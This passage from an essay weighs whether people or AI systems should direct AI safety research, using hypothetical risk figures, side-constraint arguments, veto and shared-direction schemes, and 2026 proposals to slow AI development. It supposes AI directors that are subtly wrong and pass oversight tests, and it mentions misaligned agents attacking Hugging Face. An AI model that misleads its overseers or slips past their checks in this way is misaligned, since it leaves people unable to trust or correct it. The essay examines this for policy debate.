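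The risks also depend on developers' choices, which is why Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI development is a throw of "grim cosmic dice". As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in thinking that careful companies can make AI safe, but the point is sound. For example, a laboratory that thought *p* was too high could hire more reviewers before it gave up directing the research.

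Even with made-up numbers, the exercise shows that someone can believe human direction has final value and still want an AI director when the gap in risk is wide. When the gap is tiny, a very small *S* is enough to justify human direction. With risks of 10% and 9.9%, human direction needs to add only about 0.1%.

### A small chance that the AI is wrong

An AI director might also be subtly wrong, choosing plausible projects that leave a serious danger unstudied. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% under a sound director and 60% under a subtly wrong one, and let *q* be the chance that the director is wrong. Then

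*r* = 0.05 × (1 − *q*) + 0.60 × *q* = 0.05 + 0.55*q*.

This equals the 10% risk under human direction when *q* is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. At higher values of *q*, instrumentalists should want people to direct the research, as do those who value human direction for its own sake.

Someone who thinks *S* is worth 5% of *V* would prefer human direction if *q* were above about 1%. She and an instrumentalist therefore disagree about who should direct the research only if *q* is between 1% and 9%. They might learn more from arguing about the AI system than from arguing about the value of autonomy.

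Estimating *q* is hard. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about a paper, warns that handing research to near-human-level systems might seem fine at first, and that people are already poor at catching errors in AI output. The paper proposed giving safety researchers faulty work without warning to see whether they noticed the faults. The paper's author now thinks that plan mostly doesn't work as designed, but something similar might.

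A good test could settle the question for an instrumentalist. Suppose a laboratory starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that its AI director is subtly wrong, which makes the risk 16%. A sound director always passes the laboratory's test, and a subtly wrong one passes a third of the time. A pass lowers the chance that the director is wrong to 7.7% and the risk to 9.2%, slightly below the 10% risk under human direction. But if wrong directors pass four times out of five, a pass lowers the risk only to about 14%, and people should stay in charge.

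### Limits on what a laboratory may do

Some moral views reject this kind of weighing. Most people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with her organs, even though more people would live. Nozick called limits of this kind side constraints. A constraint on handing over safety research might work like this:

1. People have a right not to have grave risks imposed on them by decision-makers they never authorised.
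2. A laboratory that let an AI system direct its safety research without public authority would violate that right.
3. Nobody may violate such a right just because the results would be better.
4. So the laboratory may not let the AI system direct the research, however much safer that would be.

On this view, nobody has to say how large *S* is, because legitimacy limits which options people may choose from.

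Some of OpenAI's statements sound like constraints. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, give human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes them as saying they would rather never build it than do so in a way that "surrenders humanity’s control over its own future". But keeping that promise would mostly mean giving up the benefits of superintelligence, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if human control were the more dangerous option. In *Our principles*, OpenAI also says it can imagine having to trade off some empowerment in future, which sounds more like weighing.

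The second premise applies equally to company staff, since the public hasn't authorised them either. The constraint is therefore a better reason to demand that the public authorise whoever directs the research than to prefer Laboratory P.

Instrumentalists can reply that the surgeon sacrifices one person to save others, whereas an AI research director would protect the same people who lost their say. Many of them would surely accept that loss to cut their risk of dying from 20% to 5%. It seems odd to insist, on their behalf, on a right that leaves them all in more danger.

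Comparing these people to a patient who refuses an operation doesn't justify the constraint, because her refusal endangers nobody else. The instrumentalist reply seems decisive when the gap in risk is large, but much less convincing when the choice is between risks of 10% and 8%.

Instrumentalists may have their own reason to want a firm rule. A company keen to hand over its research can probably find estimates of *p* and *r* that favour doing so. A ban on unauthorised handovers might therefore prevent more harm than letting each company decide by its own estimates.

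Many people who accept constraints allow exceptions for emergencies, and Nozick left open whether his constraints could be broken to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a laboratory may hand over research without authority only if this cuts the risk by more than five percentage points. It must keep human direction if handing over would cut the risk from 10% to 8%, but not if it would cut the risk from 20% to 5%. Someone who weighed the options and put *S* at 10% of *V* would reach the same verdicts in both cases.

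A cutoff can go wrong if people apply it to one year at a time. If an AI director would reduce the annual risk of catastrophe from 10% to 7%, the exception never applies. Yet after five years, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is 59% with people in charge and 70% with the AI in charge.

Somebody also has to declare the emergency, and a company that wants to hand over its research is a poor choice. The Roman Republic limited dictators' emergency powers to six months, but Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

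### Sharing the direction

People and AI systems could also share the direction of research, which might keep much of the value of human direction at little cost in safety. Suppose the risk is 10% if people direct, 8% if an AI system does, and 8.5% if they share the job in a way that preserves 80% of *S*. If *V* is 100, the expected values are:

| Value of *S* | People direct | AI directs | They share |
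|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 |
| 3 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.7 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 92.0 | 98.8 |

Sharing is the best option if *S* is 3, and in the other two rows it comes within half a point of the best. People who disagree about *S* could therefore settle on sharing without giving up much. But these numbers are favourable to sharing. If sharing were as risky as human direction, instrumentalists would have no reason to accept it.

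People might set the aims and let an AI system choose the means. For example, a public panel could decide how much weight to give emotional dependence relative to escape, and the system could pick the studies. If the panel represents the people at risk, this preserves legitimacy and much of humanity's autonomy. Panel members could answer for the aims, but someone else would have to study the system's choices to answer for those. The arrangement preserves understanding least, since the panel could set sensible aims for years without understanding any of the findings. Aims and means are also hard to separate, as the scoring rubric for weak supervision showed.

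If people keep a veto instead, they preserve some legitimacy and accountability, provided the reviewers answer to the public and have more than eight minutes for each proposal. Reviewers need to understand the research to use the veto well, but using it won't necessarily give them that understanding. A veto preserves little autonomy, because people can reject what the AI system proposes but can't choose a study it never mentions.

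A veto could make research safer or more dangerous. Suppose people sometimes block good projects, which raises the risk under a sound director from 5% to 6%, but also catch some bad ones, which lowers the risk under a subtly wrong director from 60% to 40%. The veto then reduces the overall risk if there is more than about a 5% chance that the director is subtly wrong.

A laboratory could also reserve a share of its projects, say a fifth, for people to direct. This arrangement does the most for understanding, because staff keep asking their own questions and learning why some were bad. It also preserves the autonomy of those researchers, who can take responsibility for the projects they chose. It does little for legitimacy or humanity's autonomy, since the public has no more say than before. But people who direct some research themselves would probably judge better when to veto the rest, so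 a laboratory might want both a reserved share and a veto.

### Buying time

If human direction is risky and AI direction is untested, people could slow AI development until one of them is safer. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed something like this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was persuaded by how fast AI was helping to build better AI, and by the attack on Hugging Face, which he thought could have been catastrophic if the agents had been just as misaligned but more capable.

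He argued that if a slowdown gained "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, and developers spent the time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He also wants to give the public more time to deliberate.

Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Companies would keep training models throughout.

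The most prominent objection is that rivals might not slow down. Two days after the essay, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposes any "robust regulation" of AI (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*). Senior Chinese figures also rejected a slowdown. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes Gao Wen, who directs a laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government: "Development is paramount". Another speaker, Gong Ke, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests.

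Each country's refusal gives the other a reason to refuse. Amodei shares the worry about China. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he wants to protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips.

Slower AI development could also lead to more deaths like that of Amodei's father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. It might also leave people without the defences they need. Kahn reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki considers the need to build defensive systems the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, although Pachocki still hopes companies will slow down.

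Others think Amodei asked for far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared him to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows to 50 when he should stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) later decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

### Days and weeks so far

He changed the figure after Amodei published his second essay on 30 November. In it, Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will start with a voluntary wait of 14 days. Anthropic has also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and says the delay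 helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. His median estimates are very uncertain, and those for waiting periods assume that companies keep them up throughout AI's takeoff:

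| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks |

He estimates that the postponed training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Even the proposed law would therefore gain much less than a year. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development now and try to negotiate one.

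OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and in November it proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Amodei wants the law to decide these matters, which would give the public more of a say.

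Outside evaluators have started work at Anthropic, but *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, criticizes companies for not giving evaluators the full access the companies promised. Mowshowitz also wants Dario Amodei to explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely. *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that American lawmakers were still drafting rules in early December. The United States and China had announced a dialogue on AI risks in September, but its status was unclear.

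### Whether delay changes the choice

A delay can make the future safer without making it any easier to decide who should direct research. Suppose the risks are 20% with people in charge and 5% with an AI system. Human direction is then worth the extra risk only if it adds more than 18.75% to the value of a safe future. If a delay lowers the risks to 15% and 2%, that threshold is still about 15%. But if people use the time mainly to improve their own research, and the risks become 8% and 5%, the threshold falls to about 3%.

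Slower progress would also postpone the day when AI systems became much better than people at directing research. People would meanwhile make more of the early decisions about AI systems' values and limits, and those decisions may be the hardest to revise. That would be a real gain for self-direction, even if people faced the same choice later.

OpenAI's proposed limit on AI capability could affect the choice for longer. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. In Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, they say the limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. This might keep AI directors close enough to human ability for people to check their choices. But if a far more capable director would have been much safer, people would lose that extra safety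 while the limit lasted.

Those who treat legitimacy as a constraint may gain most from a delay. Two weeks is too short to hold a public discussion and pass a law on who directs safety research, but a year or two might be enough. Once such a law passed, nobody could object that the arrangement had no public authority.

Slowing AI development also doesn't necessarily keep people in charge of safety research. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to research on making future models more capable. The company could still let a new model direct safety research from its first day, and a shorter wait would make that more tempting.
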